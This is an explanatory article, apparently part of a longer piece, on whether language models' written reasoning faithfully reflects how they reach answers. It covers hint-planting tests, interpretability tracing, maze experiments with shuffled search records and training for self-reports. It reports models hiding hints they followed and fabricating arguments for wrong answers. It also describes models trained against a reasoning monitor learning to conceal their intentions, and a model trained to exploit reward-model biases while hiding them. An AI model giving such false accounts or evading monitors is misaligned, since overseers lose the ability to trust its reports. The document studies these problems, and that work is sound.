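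The method leaves a lot unexplained. The substitute doesn't reproduce Claude exactly, and nobody can interpret the part it misses. The researchers also held fixed the network's attention, which moves information from one word to another, so they could see what Claude did with a piece of information but not why the network had moved it. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for this kind of research, extends the method to attention. The diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and each diagram took a few hours of work even for a prompt of tens of words. The addition study shows that a model can give a false account of its own method, but not how often this happens.

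Claude's explanation of the sum came after the answer, so it could not have affected it. A reasoning model writes its working first, so the working might produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found an example where it didn't. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't calculate internally, and the prompt mentioned that a person had got 4. Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (In radians, it is about 0.755.) When the researchers suggested a different answer, Claude's working led to that one instead. But when the problem needed only the square root of 0.64, Claude did work out the square root of 64, and no suggestion changed the result.

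### Planting a hint

Tracing is too slow to check thousands of answers, so most researchers use a simpler test. They ask a model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version. It uses only questions that the model gets right without the hint, and the hint always points to a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, because in a multiple-choice test the model might land on the hinted answer by chance. The score is

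faithfulness = switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted answer.

If 40 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in ten of them, the score is 25%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and the models' answers shifted with the bias, but their explanations didn't mention it. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it.

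These rates are low, but *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than ordinary language models do, and suggests that rewards based on simple rules may encourage this. But another of Anthropic's experiments shows that outcome rewards can also work against faithfulness. When researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) adds that the models often made up false arguments for the wrong answer. The reward depended only on the answer, so the training did not favor an honest account of how the model had reached it.

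Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download), using 498 multiple-choice questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for those that appealed to the user's opinion.

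These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognized. That may be so, but a final answer is also usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning.

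The hint test may also be too strict. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. Suppose a hint leads a model to misjudge one step of a chemistry problem, and that step leads to the hinted answer. The written steps produced the answer, and the account leaves out only what caused the misjudgement, much as a shopper might truthfully say that the rightmost stockings felt softer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

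Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint, though much less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that contradict themselves, for example by answering yes both to whether X is bigger than Y and to whether Y is bigger than X, with a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one model in commercial use, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. Contradiction is only one sign of unfaithful reasoning, so the true rates may be higher.

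### When the model needs its reasoning

A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything about it, because doing so requires no intermediate steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that when a task is too hard for a model to do internally, the model has to write down intermediate results in order to use them, so a reader can see them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) credits Sydney Von Arx with a similar observation in 2025.

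Emmons and colleagues had tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag next to the question, while a complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. Their measure was

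share of questions where the model silently follows the hint − share where it picks that answer without any hint.

With simple hints, this ranged from 0.03 for two of the open-weight models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but almost always disclosed this in its reasoning.

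This supports Emmons and colleagues, although the experiment can't distinguish a model that was unable to work out the hint from one that could work it out but stopped following it once it had to reason explicitly. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models vary greatly in what they can do without writing out their reasoning. Opus 4.8 hardly needed written working to multiply large numbers, but most of the other models did. So a task that forces one model to show its reasoning may not force a stronger one to. But the models often wrote out their reasoning about a hint even when they could have worked it out without doing so.

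Dhoot and colleagues also tracked this behaviour across versions of an open model, OLMo-3, saved at different stages of training. After learning from example answers, the model followed simple hints most often but was also most open about doing so. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint conflicted with it, and wrote that it was following the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of answers with one marked as better, it followed hints less often. But when it did follow one, it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. The study covers one model family and one set of questions, but it suggests that training can make an explanation more convincing without making it more accurate.

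Even reasoning that looks honest may be written after the model has decided. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined the internal states of nine open-weight models and found that they had often settled on an answer before their written reasoning reached it. This fits Yu and colleagues' earlier finding that an outcome reward preserves written reasoning only where the model needs it.

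### Training on the wrong reasoning

If a model doesn't always need its written reasoning to be true, it may not need to learn from true reasoning either. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this on mazes of 30 by 30 cells, where a program could check every step. The reasoning consisted of records from A*, a standard search method. A* scores each cell by adding the number of steps taken to reach it to the fewest steps that could remain if there were no walls. For example, a cell three steps from the start, and two columns and four rows from the goal, scores 3 + 6 = 9. A* always explores the lowest-scoring cell next.

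The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For some models, the training data contained only the correct path through each maze. For others, it contained the A* record followed by the path. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the records, so each maze came with the record from an unrelated maze but kept its own correct path. They then trained some of the models further with GRPO, which rewarded correct paths. They trained one set of models on mazes without loops and another on cave-like mazes with loops.

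| Correct paths on new mazes of the same type (%) | Without loops | Without loops, after GRPO | Cave-like | Cave-like, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | – | – | – |
| Correct search records | 79.9 | 89.6 | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Records from other mazes | 83.3 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 98.5 |

Models trained on the wrong search records did as well as models trained on correct ones, or better, though they never wrote a valid record themselves. The models trained on correct records didn't always write valid ones either. On the cave-like mazes, GRPO raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

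In this experiment, learning from errors happens during GRPO. The model with shuffled records improved from 83.3% to nearly perfect by learning only from a score on its path, even though the steps it wrote beforehand were wrong every time. In this case, the model didn't need to give a true account of its reasoning to improve.

Writing some kind of record still helped a lot, since the model trained on paths alone solved only a tenth of the mazes. It is unclear why an irrelevant record helps. When the researchers shuffled only some of the records in a smaller set of 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share of shuffled records grew. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a paper about the same experiments, suggests that a consistent pattern may matter more than a meaningful one. The extra text may also help by giving the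 network more computation before it chooses a path.

It is unclear how far this applies beyond mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results with Qwen3 8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, so the finding isn't limited to models trained only on mazes. But these models could evidently find a path without using the content of the record. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper needs the working for those particular numbers, and Dhoot and colleagues' complex hints seem closer to that case. Valmeekam and colleagues write that intermediate text can, but need not, have a meaning people can interpret. Their results are a good reason not to infer sound reasoning from right answers, but they don't show that the content of reasoning never matters.

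### Training models to report on themselves

Models can also learn to give truer accounts, but a trainer must know a model's real reason to reward the model for stating it. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this problem by creating the reasons. Plunkett trained models on examples of choices that followed set weights, such as how much natural light should count relative to quiet surroundings when choosing a flat. The models had to learn the weights from these examples, and they could report them accurately when asked.

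Training the models further on such reports made the reports even more accurate. It also improved the models' accounts of other complex decisions, including ones the experiment had not taught them to make. A model that had only memorized the right descriptions for its training cases would not have improved at describing other decisions.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their features represent, how their internal activity affects the output, and which words of the input influenced an answer. They took the correct answers for this training from methods for examining a network's insides. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds. Models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them, even when the other models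 were much more capable. This suggests that a model has some access to its own workings. But the training can only be as good as the methods that supply the answers, and some of those, like the saliency maps for images, can mislead.

A third approach is to make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. *CRoS* trains models with a reward based on what happens when their reasoning is scrambled, and reports gains in both accuracy and faithfulness. Neither this reward nor the one Yu and colleagues added requires anyone to know the model's real reason in advance.

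So a language model can give a more accurate account than the one Claude gave of its sum. However, these experiments measured how accurate the accounts became and did not test whether a model with accurate accounts learns more from its mistakes.

### Correcting the stated reason

Suppose Claude had answered 85 instead of 95 for 36 + 59 and explained that it forgot to carry the 1. The explanation would fit the wrong answer, because 3 + 5 = 8 and 6 + 9 ends in 5. But if Claude had used its usual method of combining a rough total with the last digit, it would not have carried anything. The error might have come from a rough total near 88 instead of 92, since the closest number to 88 that ends in 5 is 85. A reminder to carry would not correct that estimate.

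The reminder might still work if it made Claude write the sum out, because Claude would then carry the 1 instead of estimating. Training on the right answer could work too. Backpropagation goes back through the calculations that produced the 85, including the rough total, and doesn't use Claude's explanation of the mistake. An unfaithful account is therefore mainly a problem for a person or program that reads it to decide what to change.

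Correcting a step in written reasoning helps only if the rest of the answer relies on that step. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by making one step wrong in a small open model's correct solutions, deleting everything after it and having the model continue. On school mathematics problems, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, and in nearly all the rest the model carried on as if the step had been right. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, 40.9% went wrong. When the researchers changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% went wrong, so the gap wasn't due to the kind of error introduced. They didn't test repairing wrong steps, but the results suggest that a repair will often make no difference on problems the model finds easy.

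An explanation can also persuade a reader that there is nothing to correct. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another model's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the model's full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. Other tests have found that reading the reasoning helps.

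Penalizing a model for what it writes is even riskier. Dhoot and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which found that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. The correction then changes the model's stated reason without changing its real one.

Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models. The training also penalized the model for mentioning these biases, so it did not reveal them when asked. One was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model often added such a verse, and its own explanations would not have revealed why. But Lindsey and colleagues found features that represented the biases, and suppressing those features cut the probability of the extra verse from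 about 48% to 12%.

The same features explained less of another habit. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate", which was another of the supposed biases. Most of the influence towards that answer came through pathways that didn't involve those features, probably because training had rewarded chocolate in recipes directly. If the model had explained its answer as an attempt to please reward models, the explanation would have been true, but correcting only that motive would have left most of those pathways in place.
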